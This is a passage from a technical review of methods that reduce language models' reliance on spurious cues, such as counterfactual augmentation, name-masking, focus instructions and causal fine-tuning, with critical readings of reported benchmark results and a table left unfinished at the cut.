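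The researchers also gave the trained models 1,024 examples from each held-out dataset. SIT's score on CoLA then rose to 69.03%, compared with 38.16% for ordinary tuning. They regard this as a sign of better learning, but 69.03% is 720 of 1,043 items, one fewer than always answering "acceptable" would get right. The examples may have taught the model little more than which words to use. On DBpedia, SIT reached 93.16% and ordinary tuning 76.33%, both far above what any constant answer would score, since the dataset has 14 equally common categories. With the extra examples, SIT fell from 39.89% to 35.21% on mismatched MNLI and from 56.34% to 43.66% on WNLI. Both lower scores are almost exactly what always answering "entailment" would give.

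### Removing the causal penalties

The reduced versions of SIT were meant to show that the two penalties cause the gains. This table gives the results on the held-out datasets for which Chen and colleagues report them, leaving out mismatched MNLI, where the pattern is the same as on the matched part:

| Dataset | Full SIT | Without identifiability loss | Without task distinction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
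| Gigaword | 20.08 | 19.57 | 19.14 |
| SQuAD | 70.29 | 69.59 | 69.04 |
| SST-2 | 93.23 | 92.89 | 91.74 |
| MRPC | 70.1 | 31.62 | 31.62 |
| QQP | 68.24 | 63.18 | 63.19 |
| MNLI, matched | 39.62 | 35.28 | 31.82 |
| QNLI | 55.96 | 44.28 | 50.45 |
| RTE | 62.09 | 52.35 | 47.29 |
| WNLI | 56.34 | 54.93 | 43.66 |

On Gigaword and SQuAD, removing either penalty alone makes little difference. Without the identifiability loss, SIT keeps 7.06 points of its 7.57-point lead over ordinary tuning on Gigaword, and 7.72 of its 8.42-point lead on SQuAD. Most of these gains must therefore come from something else, unless one penalty alone has about the same effect as both. Chen and colleagues report no version with both penalties removed. The reconstruction decoder is one possible source of the gains, since it gives the model a second training signal and adds 254 million parameters during training. They did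 not test a version without the decoder, or one whose mask lets every factor through.

Removing either penalty seems to lower scores much more on the tasks that compare two sentences, but most of the lower scores are what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Both reduced models apparently answer "no" to every pair in MRPC and to nearly every pair in QQP. On WNLI, removing the task distinction loss lowers the score from 56.34% to 43.66%. A model could get the first score by always answering "not entailment" and the second by always answering "entailment", without understanding the sentences.

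The penalties may have helped the full model learn to compare sentences, or this training run may have happened to succeed where the others got stuck. Chen and colleagues give one score for each version and no measure of how much scores vary between runs, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Repeated runs of every version, with PAWS accuracy for each, would show how often the model learns to detect paraphrases with and without the penalties.

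Even a reliable effect on accuracy would not show that SIT had found causal factors. Chen and colleagues do not show which factors the mask selected for each task or what those factors represent. They also do not test the model on edited texts, such as reviews with "pizza" changed to "sushi".

### Publication and later work

Chen and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and have not revised it since. It appears to have no peer-reviewed version and no independent replication. They promised to release the code on publication. They named reasoning tasks and larger language models as future work, and noted that a large model's existing knowledge might require a different graph.

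In *Task Knowledge Injection via Interpolations and Reinstatement for Large Language Model Generalization*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) also attribute poor generalisation after instruction tuning to spurious correlations between inputs and targets, but they use a different method. They inject knowledge of the task explicitly, through what they call latent task adaptation and knowledge reinstatement.

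## Changing the training data so that the cue carries no information

Structural instruction tuning leaves the training data unchanged, so a model can still lower its prediction loss by using food words. Several groups have instead edited the data until the cue no longer predicts the answer, so using the cue doesn't lower the loss in ordinary training. This still requires knowing which features are causal, which can come from crowd workers, another language model, labels for each feature or recorded experiments.

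### Rewriting each example with the opposite answer

Take the thousand reviews by pizza lovers and add a second version of each, with the opposite opinion about the same food:

| Reviews | Original data | With the second versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | 450 | 500 |
| Pizza, negative | 50 | 500 |
| Sushi, positive | 50 | 500 |
| Sushi, negative | 450 | 500 |

The food now matches the label in half of the reviews, no better than guessing, while the opinion words are as reliable as before. Each new version of a review is an intervention on the opinion with the food held fixed. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation.

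Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,440 film reviews. Each new version had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and change no more than necessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film, and raised the rating from 3 out of 10 to 8. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

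They then compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The Bi-LSTM in the table is an older kind of network that learned from these reviews alone, without pretraining:

| Model | Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Bi-LSTM | Originals and revisions | 81.5% | 92.0% |
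| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Originals and revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Simple word-based classifiers trained only on the originals associated "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The editors had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data the words appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either.

Some of the improvement on revised reviews may come from exposure to the editors' style in training, which BERT could learn to recognise with 77.3% accuracy. Text from other domains is a better test, although the task is still sentiment analysis. Training on the paired data raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

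The same procedure reduced accuracy on ordinary examples more in natural language inference. With 8,300 training examples, adding revisions raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with a rewritten first sentence from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### When the edits cover only some of the causes

Editors usually change only one thing to reverse a label. Suppose a photo caption mentions two children eating a pizza, and the second sentence is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make this sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears once with each label, just as an irrelevant word would, even though changing it to "three" would also have made the sentence false. The learner therefore can't distinguish a causal feature that the editors left unchanged from a spurious one.

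Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a simple linear model that editing too small a part of the causal signal can be worse than not editing at all. They also sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference examples at a time. The columns give accuracy on test items made by each type of edit:

| Training data | Words inserted | Words replaced | Negation changed |
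|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Pairs made by inserting words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

The model improved on the type of edit it had seen and got worse on the others. The human edits also strengthened an old shortcut, the link between negation words and the label "contradiction". On MNLI items that contained a negation but were not contradictions, models trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, while those trained on ordinary data scored 63.3%.

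More varied edits helped when the amount of data stayed fixed, and one way to get more variety is to have a language model write the edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) did this for sentiment and allowed larger changes to the text. In some settings, models trained on the generated reviews did better than models trained on human revisions, including on reviews from other sources. Some later methods train on matched pairs of prompts with a reward instead of a fixed target answer.

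The 2019 sentiment results are now mostly of historical interest, because better pretraining provides some of the same benefit. In Joshi and He's tests on MNLI, a new domain for the models, human-made pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### Replacing names with letters

In a formal logic problem, nearly every name is irrelevant. If all cats are mammals and Wren is a cat, then Wren is a mammal, and the argument works with any other three terms. A model that knows a lot about cats might answer from that knowledge instead of following the argument. Editors can delete the names from such a problem instead of writing a second version of it.

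Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, describe these problems with the following graph:

```
E ──> X <── S ──> Y
^                 ^
└────── U ────────┘
```

X is the text of the problem, which comes from E, the events or things named in it, and S, its logical structure. Y is the reasoning and the answer, and should depend only on S. But pretraining has left the model with associations between names and answers, which Gui and Ji represent as a confounder, U. The model can therefore reach an answer by the route X ← E ← U → Y without working out the structure.

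Their method, causality-aware post-training (CAPT), blocks this route in two steps:

1. In event estimation, GPT-4o-mini finds the events and entities in a problem, with the help of a few hand-corrected examples, and replaces each with a numbered symbol.
2. In event intervention, a program gives each symbol a random capital letter. The names now depend on neither U nor the structure.

With the names out of play, the prediction becomes

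P(Y | X) = Σ_s P(Y | s) · P(s | X).

The model has to work out the structure s from the text and the answer from the structure. Gui and Ji fine-tune a model on the rewritten problems, usually with the reasoning written out, and rewrite the test problems the same way.

Here are the facts that matter in one of their problems, with letters chosen for illustration:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
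| Every Mersenne prime is a prime number. | Every Q is a D. |
| Prime numbers are natural numbers. | D are M. |
| Natural numbers are integers. | M are T. |
| Integers are real numbers. | T are B. |
| Every real number is real. | Every B is W. |
| 127 is a Mersenne prime. True or false: 127 is not real. | K is a Q. True or false: K is not W. |

The answer is "false" in both versions. But it is easy to make small mistakes when rewriting. In Gui and Ji's own hand-corrected version, the question contains the symbol for "real number" where it should have the one for "real". This mistake doesn't change the answer, but a similar one could in another problem.

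The letters have to be assigned at random. When Gui and Ji assigned them in alphabetical order, the model learned faster at first but ended up clearly worse. A plausible reason is that a letter's position in the alphabet then indicates its role in the problem, which makes the position a new spurious feature.

### What the event-swap test shows

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of yes-or-no problems. PrOntoQA contains chains of deductions like the one about 127. CLadder asks questions about causes and probabilities and supplies the numbers. Each set has a version with familiar names, one with names swapped so that the statements are implausible, and one with random strings such as "xvua" as names. The scores below are for models trained with written reasoning on problems with familiar names:

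| Problems | Training examples | Method | Familiar names | Swapped names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100 | Ordinary | 99.50% | 70.75% | 79.00% |
| PrOntoQA | 100 | CAPT | 87.50% | 82.50% | 81.00% |
| PrOntoQA | Full training | Ordinary | 100% | 74.00% | 83.75% |
| PrOntoQA | Full training | CAPT | 99.50% | 93.00% | 96.75% |
| CLadder | 100 | Ordinary | 67.98% | 68.85% | 62.70% |
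| CLadder | 100 | CAPT | 75.96% | 77.98% | 69.43% |
| CLadder | Full training | Ordinary | 95.38% | 95.67% | 88.09% |
| CLadder | Full training | CAPT | 93.08% | 94.62% | 88.57% |

On PrOntoQA, a model trained the ordinary way was almost perfect with familiar names but lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the names were swapped, and more data barely helped. CAPT raised accuracy on swapped names by 11.75 points after 100 examples and by 19 points after full training, which is good evidence that the names had been misleading the model.

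After training on 100 examples, though, CAPT lowered accuracy with familiar names from 99.50% to 87.50%. Gui and Ji say that such drops stay within 3%, which is true after full training but not here. The ordinary model presumably relied partly on the names themselves to reach 99.50%, so removing them should lower accuracy somewhat.

On CLadder, by contrast, the fully trained ordinary model did as well with swapped names as with familiar ones, so CAPT had no dependence on plausible names to remove. CAPT scored about a point lower on the swapped problems. After 100 examples, CAPT gained between 7 and 9 points on all three versions, including the one with familiar names, so the gain can't come mainly from robustness to swapped names. The rewritten problems may be easier to learn, because a letter replaces a phrase such as "husbands who set the alarm".

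Comparisons with other models also have to allow for the fact that CAPT rewrites the test problems. After 100 examples, the small CAPT model beat GPT-4o on swapped PrOntoQA problems, by 82.50% to 80.25%, but only GPT-4o had to read the misleading names. After full training, the ordinary model scored 83.75% with random strings and 74.00% with swapped names, so removing misleading names at test time may account for about half of CAPT's 19-point gain. Running an ordinarily trained model on the rewritten test problems would test this.

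None of these tests involves a new task. The method also works only when the names are irrelevant. It would ruin a sentiment task, for example, by replacing "amazing" with a letter. Gui and Ji acknowledge that it may remove useful context and that they have tried it only on problems with two possible answers.

### Training on both versions

Training a model on the original and rewritten problems together removes the need to rewrite its inputs later. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) did this with 1,500 CLadder problems, replacing the names with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. Unlike the edits to film reviews, these rewrites keep the answer the same, so the pairs teach the model that the names should make no difference. An extra loss penalises the model for giving different answer probabilities to the two versions.

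The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy before and after this training. CRASS questions are about what would have happened if an everyday situation had been different, and e-CARE questions are about everyday causes and effects. Neither benchmark was in the fine-tuning data. Both concern causation, as CLadder does, but their multiple-choice questions differ enough from CLadder's calculations to be almost new tasks.

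| Benchmark | Original names | Placeholders | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 62.5% to 86.8% | 54.5% to 89.3% | 8.0 to −2.5 |
| CRASS | 84.5% to 87.0% | 50.5% to 62.2% | 34.0 to 24.8 |
| e-CARE | 81.5% to 81.0% | 58.5% to 62.2% | 23.0 to 18.8 |

Training on the pairs accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. Training on the original problems alone widened the CLadder gap to 9.5 points, while training on both versions without the extra loss reduced it to 1.0. On a larger set of 274 CRASS questions, the pairs alone reduced the gap from 34.3 to 18.2 points, and with the extra loss it was 23.4.

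On a larger sample of 1,000 e-CARE questions, the gap narrowed only from 20.7 to 18.7 points. One reason may be that a question about everyday events may be impossible to answer once placeholders hide what the events are, whereas CLadder problems state every probability needed for the answer. That change should affect a model's answers, for the same reason that an inference model should not ignore word overlap.

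A smaller gap can also mean that a model got worse. After the same kind of training, the CLadder gap of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, fell from 4.5 points to zero, mainly because accuracy on the original problems dropped from 58.5% to 55.0%, while accuracy with placeholders rose by only a point. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also didn't benefit, but the 3-billion-parameter version succeeded in all three training runs.

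### Naming the feature in the instruction

Deleting or balancing a feature treats it the same way in every task, but a feature such as food in a review can be irrelevant to one question and the answer to another. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to vary how the model treats a feature. Its method, focus instruction tuning, adds a sentence to the prompt specifying which feature to use, which to ignore, or both, and changes the target answer accordingly.

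Suppose that pizza goes with "positive" in the data and the review is "The pizza was awful":

| Added instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Use the opinion | Negative |
| Ignore the food | Negative |
| Use the food | Positive |

If y is the true label and y_s is the label that goes with the spurious feature, the target is y_s when the instruction says to use that feature and y in every other case. Training minimises the average of

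−log p(target | task instruction, focus instruction, text).

In the controlled experiments, Lamb and colleagues also balanced the data so that the spurious feature carried no information about the true label. With three possible labels, y_s was the right answer a third of the time. The feature therefore helped the model only when the instruction was to use it.

The experiments tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on natural language inference, with genre as the spurious feature. The training texts came from government documents, fiction and travel writing, and each genre was associated with its own label. The models largely followed the focus instructions whether the genre's label matched the true label in 90% of the test items or only 10%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

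In a test on a new domain, using three genres absent from training (including face-to-face conversation), the models still scored above 80% when told to judge the inference or ignore the genre. They did poorly when told to go by the genre, because they had never learned which labels went with the new genres.

To test unseen features, Lamb and colleagues used BBQ, a set of questions in which a social stereotype suggests one answer and the facts in the text may support another. They trained models to use or ignore six kinds of social characteristic, then tested the models on three more. Accuracy on the new characteristics was high and close to accuracy on the original six. The models had apparently learned something general about what "ignore" means, at least within the same task and for characteristics whose stereotypes they had already learned in pretraining.

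The main fine-tuned baseline makes these results look more impressive than they are, because it was trained on the same examples and targets but without the focus instructions. Without them, "The pizza was awful" is labelled "negative" in one place and "positive" in another with nothing to explain the difference, so the model can't learn when to give each answer. In a separate comparison on BBQ, focus instruction tuning reduced bias about as well as methods made for that purpose. Its advantage is that a user can change which feature the model ignores.

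Lamb and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside the training data and found no gain. After focus tuning on inference, accuracy on MMLU fell from 30.4% to 29.6% for the Llama model and from 29.4% to 29.0% for the Mistral model. They present this as evidence that the method does no harm, but all four scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little accuracy to lose.

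The method requires labels for the spurious feature during training, and the user has to know which feature to name. A user who doesn't suspect that the reviews came from pizza lovers won't tell the model to ignore the food.

### Showing experiments

The methods above rely on people or models that can already identify what is irrelevant. Training data can also include examples of how to find out. If D and E rise and fall together, we can't tell from observing them whether D affects E or something else affects both, but we can tell if the record includes someone setting D to a new value and watching E.

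*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can learn to experiment by imitating someone else's experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph. An expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. The model trained only on records of what the expert saw and did.

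D never affected E in the training graphs, even indirectly, but in the test graphs the strongest influence on E ran through D. The learner now had to run its own experiments, notice this new connection and use it. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had given the highest value or following correlations.

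So the learner had picked up a method that worked on a causal link missing from its training data. The task was still to find and use causes, and the test required the learner to run experiments. An instruction-tuned model given a finished review can't experiment by changing the food and asking the writer to review it again.

Explanations in the training data can help where experiments are impossible. In another of their environments, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and every rewarded object stood out in all three ways, so it was impossible to tell from the rewards alone which property mattered. Learners that also predicted explanations mentioning shape later chose the object with the unusual shape, and those that predicted explanations about colour or texture chose by those properties instead. Explanations during training can thus have the same effect as a focus instruction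 in the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then turned a related game into text and tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on it without fine-tuning. The prompt showed four games in which one of two properties, such as colour or shape, mattered. The model could handle a game in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning. Either helped somewhat, and the model was most reliable with both. This was not zero-shot generalisation, because the prompt contained four examples, and the researchers had selected them for how well they worked on the first two properties.

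### Teaching causal rules

A more direct approach is to state a rule of causal reasoning many times with different variables. One such rule is transitivity: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Another is d-separation, a test for determining from a causal graph which variables are independent once the values of others are known.

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a model on demonstrations of these rules. The training graphs were simple chains, such as A → B → C, with some noisy variations. The model could then apply the rules to longer chains, reversed chains and graphs with branches. Since the variable names carry no information about the answer, memorised facts about the world can't easily explain its success on larger graphs.

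The graphs are new, but the model practised the same rule in training. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on such demonstrations and found significant gains on two causal benchmarks, CLEAR and Corr2Cause, the second of which tests whether a model can infer causes from a list of correlations. In some cases the model did better than GPT-4. This is closer to transfer to a new task, although both benchmarks still consist of questions about causes and effects. Improvement on them doesn't show that a model has stopped using food words to judge sentiment.

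### Whether causal answers go beyond word matching

A model can also learn to answer causal questions by matching words, and the paired questions in *CausalFlip* test for this. Each pair of questions concerns three events, such as umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season. The monsoon increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, but neither causes the other. One question asks whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. The other asks whether the monsoon will increase umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set.

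Other sets of events form chains, in which one event causes the next, or colliders, in which two events cause a third. Each part of the benchmark also has sets with a different causal structure that reverses the usual answers, so the wording of a question does not give its answer away. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B in three ways:

| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
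| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning, then answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning, gradually removed from the loss | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model seems to have learned very little from answer-only training. It scored about the same as the untrained model, whereas a model that always copied the answer from the matching training question would score 0%. The study instead attributes the low scores to reliance on similar wording.

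Training on written reasoning helped much more. To score 89%, the model must have done more than copy answers, but it may not have worked out the causal structure. The training text for the common-cause questions states that there is no causal path from the first event to the second, and each test question uses three events that also occur in a training question. The model could have memorised the structure for each set of events and applied it to the matching test question. Test questions about entirely new events would rule this out.

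In a further test, the researchers put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Average accuracy fell by 16.1 points with ordinary reasoning and by 9.2 points with the method that gradually removes reasoning from the loss. They conclude that the gradual method relies less on surface wording. However, that method removes the earliest words from the loss first, so it stopped training on the irrelevant passage before it started removing the reasoning. Placing the passage in the middle or at the end would be a fairer test.

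The benchmark's experiments did not include a model trained on causal rules. Such a model could not have memorised the structure for any test event, because Vashishtha and colleagues' demonstrations do not involve umbrellas or monsoons.

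## Separating stable from shifting features inside the model

To rewrite training data, someone has to know which parts of a text are irrelevant. Other methods leave the data unchanged and act on the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes between reading a text and giving an answer. These methods still have to tell stable features from shifting ones. One method compares several sources of data, and another compares the model with its pretrained version. Others rely on a person's judgement or on the pattern of changes that fine-tuning makes.

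### Modules shared between tasks

Training one model on several tasks can itself create spurious features. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of the pizza lovers' reviews and also to name the food. It has to represent the food for the second task, which makes the food available as a cue for the first. Food and sentiment also correlate in these reviews.

In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) call a common cause of two tasks' labels a label-label confounder. In a simple two-task case, they prove that the most accurate classifier for one task gives some weight to the other task's features whenever the labels correlate. Even if the labels don't correlate, a classifier trained on limited data gives those features some weight by chance.

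Another experiment trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side. Networks that learned both digits together had slightly higher training accuracy than networks that learned one digit at a time (98.7% against 98.1%), but lower validation accuracy (84.6% against 87.4%). They were also more sensitive to the pixels of the wrong digit.

The proposed remedy splits the shared network into K modules. A table A has a row for each task and a column for each module, with entries between 0 and 1. The answer for task t is

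ŷ_t = f_t( A_t1·Φ₁(x) + … + A_tK·Φ_K(x) ),

where Φ_i(x) is the output of module i and f_t is the predictor for that task. One penalty makes the modules' outputs uncorrelated, and another keeps most of the table close to zero without letting a few modules do all the work. A third compares environments. For each entry A_ti, it takes the slope of task t's loss in each environment, which shows whether using module i more would help there. It then penalises the variance of these slopes.

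Suppose using a food module more would lower the sentiment loss on one website (slope −0.3) and raise it on another (slope +0.3). The variance of the two slopes is 0.09, so the module adds to the penalty. A tone module with a slope of −0.2 on both sites adds nothing, because its slopes don't vary. The idea comes from invariant risk minimisation, but Hu and colleagues apply the penalty only to the table, because a complex predictor could keep the original penalty low by overfitting.

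They tested the method on five datasets, using the training and validation sets as the two environments. It outperformed ordinary multi-task training by an average of 5.5%. Two methods that only reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients gained 3.5% each, and invariant risk minimisation gained 1.4%. Without the invariance penalty, the new method still gained 3.0%, so more than half of the improvement came from the modules and the other penalties.

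Four of the five datasets consist of images. The fifth, MovieLens, covers films and includes the words in their titles. The gain there was only 1.1%, but the dataset does provide an example of a spurious feature. In the ordinary model, one module used for children's films responded most to the title words "strip" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest this is because some children's titles contain "club", which often occurs with those words in the titles of crime and war films. With the penalties, the module for children's films responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle".

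All the tests used tasks the model had been trained on, but with shifted data. The method could not do a new task without further training, because the table has no row for it. Structural instruction tuning, which came later, avoids this by computing the row from the instruction.

### Why a hidden cause changes the right prediction

Many fine-tuning datasets come from a single source, so there is nothing to compare. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, propose a method for this case. They assume that the text x causes the label y, and that a hidden variable u influences both. A change of environment, written σ, alters how u influences the text but leaves everything else the same. By the law of total probability,

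p(y | x; σ) = Σ_u p(y | u, x) · p(u | x; σ).

The first factor is the same in every environment, but the second is not, because the same text can be evidence for a different value of u when the link between the text and u changes. A model that has learned p(y | x) perfectly in training can therefore be wrong in use, even though the rule that produces the label has not changed.

In a simplified example, a hidden variable has two equally common values, books and phone chargers. 80% of book reviews are positive, but only 20% of charger reviews are. The model's only input is the name of the shop. In training, 90% of the reviews that name shop A are about books. Later, the shops swap their stock.

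| Situation | Chance that a review naming shop A is about a book | Chance that it is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% |
| After the swap | 10% | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% |
| Someone writes "shop A" into every review | 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% |

The last row is p(y | do(x)). The intervention breaks the link between product and shop name, so the chance of a book returns to its overall value:

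p(y | do(x)) = Σ_u p(y | u, x) · p(u).

Yu and colleagues propose aiming for this prediction when nobody knows how the environment will change. The proposal assumes that the hidden variable keeps its overall distribution. It is also cautious, because a model that predicted 50% would ignore useful information if the shops did not swap their stock.

The formula can't be used directly because u is hidden, and these assumptions alone aren't enough to determine p(y | do(x)) from the data. Yu and colleagues therefore add assumptions about the structure of the text. They call the resulting graph a scaffold for designing the method and do not claim that language literally follows it.

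### A frozen view and a tuned view

Causal fine-tuning gets its second point of comparison from the model itself. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model while it fine-tunes another, so each text has two representations, r₀ from the frozen copy and r₁ from the tuned one. The method then works in three steps:

1. A small network extracts a stable part, C, from both representations. Its loss is ‖p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁)‖² − H(p(c | r₀)) − H(p(c | r₁)). The first term makes the two versions of C agree. The entropy terms, H, stop the network from achieving agreement by giving every text the same C.
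2. Another network extracts a shifting part, Φ, from the model's first layer. It divides the text into ten stretches, averages the word vectors in each, and averages the results. Φ therefore reflects which words occur but very little about their order.
3. A classifier combines the C of the current text with the Φ of 20 texts drawn at random from the same batch, and averages the 20 predictions.

If Φ contains the shop's name, the third step in effect estimates how positive this review would be if its shop name were replaced with those from other reviews. The result approximates p(y | do(x)) if Φ captures the path by which the hidden cause biases the model and C captures everything that determines the label.

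The algorithm also shuffles Φ during training. A shuffled Φ carries no information about the right answer, so the classifier gains little by using it, and the full method should be close to one that uses C alone.

Yu and colleagues tested this on BERT with Amazon and Yelp reviews, using 5,000 reviews per class, a fifth of them for validation. In one experiment they added one of two meaningless endings to "the" and "and". In another they inserted strings resembling source names, such as "amazon.xxx". The added ending or string agreed with the sentiment label in 90% of the training reviews, while agreement in the test reviews ranged from 90% to 10%. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs.

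Weight averaging, the main competing method in the table, averages the model's parameters from several points in training and has no causal component. The last column roughly estimates the share of reviews on which the model relies on the cue, calculated as the fall in its score divided by the 80-point fall in agreement.

| Cue | Training | 90% agreement | 10% agreement | Implied reliance on the cue |
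|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words, Yelp | Ordinary | 92.89 | 49.24 | 55% |
| Stop words, Yelp | Weight averaging | 92.82 | 62.92 | 37% |
| Stop words, Yelp | Causal fine-tuning | 93.03 | 58.40 | 43% |
| Stop words, Amazon | Ordinary | 92.39 | 49.33 | 54% |
| Stop words, Amazon | Weight averaging | 92.19 | 59.75 | 41% |
| Stop words, Amazon | Causal fine-tuning | 92.37 | 56.40 | 45% |
| Source strings | Ordinary | 91.39 | 37.78 | 67% |
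| Source strings | Weight averaging | 91.26 | 47.41 | 55% |
| Source strings | Causal fine-tuning | 90.59 | 49.22 | 52% |

When the cue reverses, causal fine-tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning by 11.44 points on the source strings. But the two classes are the same size, so guessing would score about 50, and the method raises the model from below that level to about that level on those strings. By the rough calculation, the model still relies on the cue for about half of the reviews.

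Weight averaging did better on the stop words in both datasets and slightly worse on the source strings. Yu and colleagues report significance tests for the source strings only down to 50% agreement, where the difference between the two methods was not significant. Weight averaging thus provides most of the protection against these cues without any causal structure.

They argue that causal fine-tuning has the advantage when the shift is severe. To test this, they made the planted cue in the Amazon reviews four and eight times as strong. Causal fine-tuning then led at every level of agreement, but never by more than 1.3 points. At 10% agreement, it led by 42.42 to 41.15 with the cue four times as strong and by 33.11 to 33.05 with it eight times as strong, so the lead did not grow with the strength of the cue.

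Another experiment supports part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen view with a second copy of the tuned one, the score on reversed source strings fell to 37.24, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. The gain therefore depends on the contrast with the pretrained model. Averaging the weights of the pretrained and tuned models did not reproduce the gain and scored only 31.83.

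The shuffled Φ's contribution is less clear. A classifier that used only C scored 57.75 on reversed Yelp stop words, close to the full method's 58.40, but 42.25 on reversed source strings, well below the full method's 49.22. Perhaps the random Φ acts as noise that reduces overfitting. Φ alone scored 89.81 on the source strings at 90% agreement and 12.60 at 10%, nearly what a model would score by always following the cue. Φ had evidently captured the cue, though the cue still affected C.

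More data also reduced the benefit. With about 7,000 reviews per class, the difference between causal and ordinary fine-tuning on the stop words was no longer significant.

Every experiment uses sentiment classification for both training and testing, so there is no unseen task. The training and test data differ only in how often a planted cue matches the label.

### Decoding a feature and changing it

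Φ contains the cue, but a model may not use it. Researchers often look for features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a text). A probe shows whether the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

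Suppose a sentiment model stores tone as t and food as f, each either +1 or −1, and answers "positive" when

2t + b·f > 0.

A probe can read the food perfectly from f whatever the value of b, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores the food from one that relies on it alone. Intervening on f does distinguish them, because flipping it never changes the answer when b is 0 and always changes it when b is 3.

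Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of such an intervention as

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x),

where a is an activation, a′ is the value it takes on another input, and m measures the output. For example, x could be "The teacher", the other input "The teachers", and m the model's preference for "are" over "is". If replacing a by a′ makes "are" much more likely, the activation helps to determine the verb. This is the do(x) of the earlier examples, applied inside the network instead of to the text.

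*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early test of this kind, in which Elazar and colleagues used a probe to find the direction in which a model encoded a feature, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much performance changed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared individual features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each matched a truth probe, then again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

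Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally sized set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The difference was smaller, 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing the shared features mostly turned "True" into "False", whether or not the statement was true, so it did not make the model more honest.

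*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in networks that count objects in images, some middle-layer activations affected the answer even though a probe could hardly read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from activations that had no effect on the answer.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) connects this distinction to generalisation. The researchers tried two ways of predicting from the internals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether its answer was right. One method trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. The other took the part of the representation that interventions had shown to matter for the task, inserted it while the model processed other prompts, and checked whether the model then answered as it should.

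In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell within a given range. The table shows how well each method distinguished right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Prompts | Probe | Transplanted causal feature |
|---|---|---|
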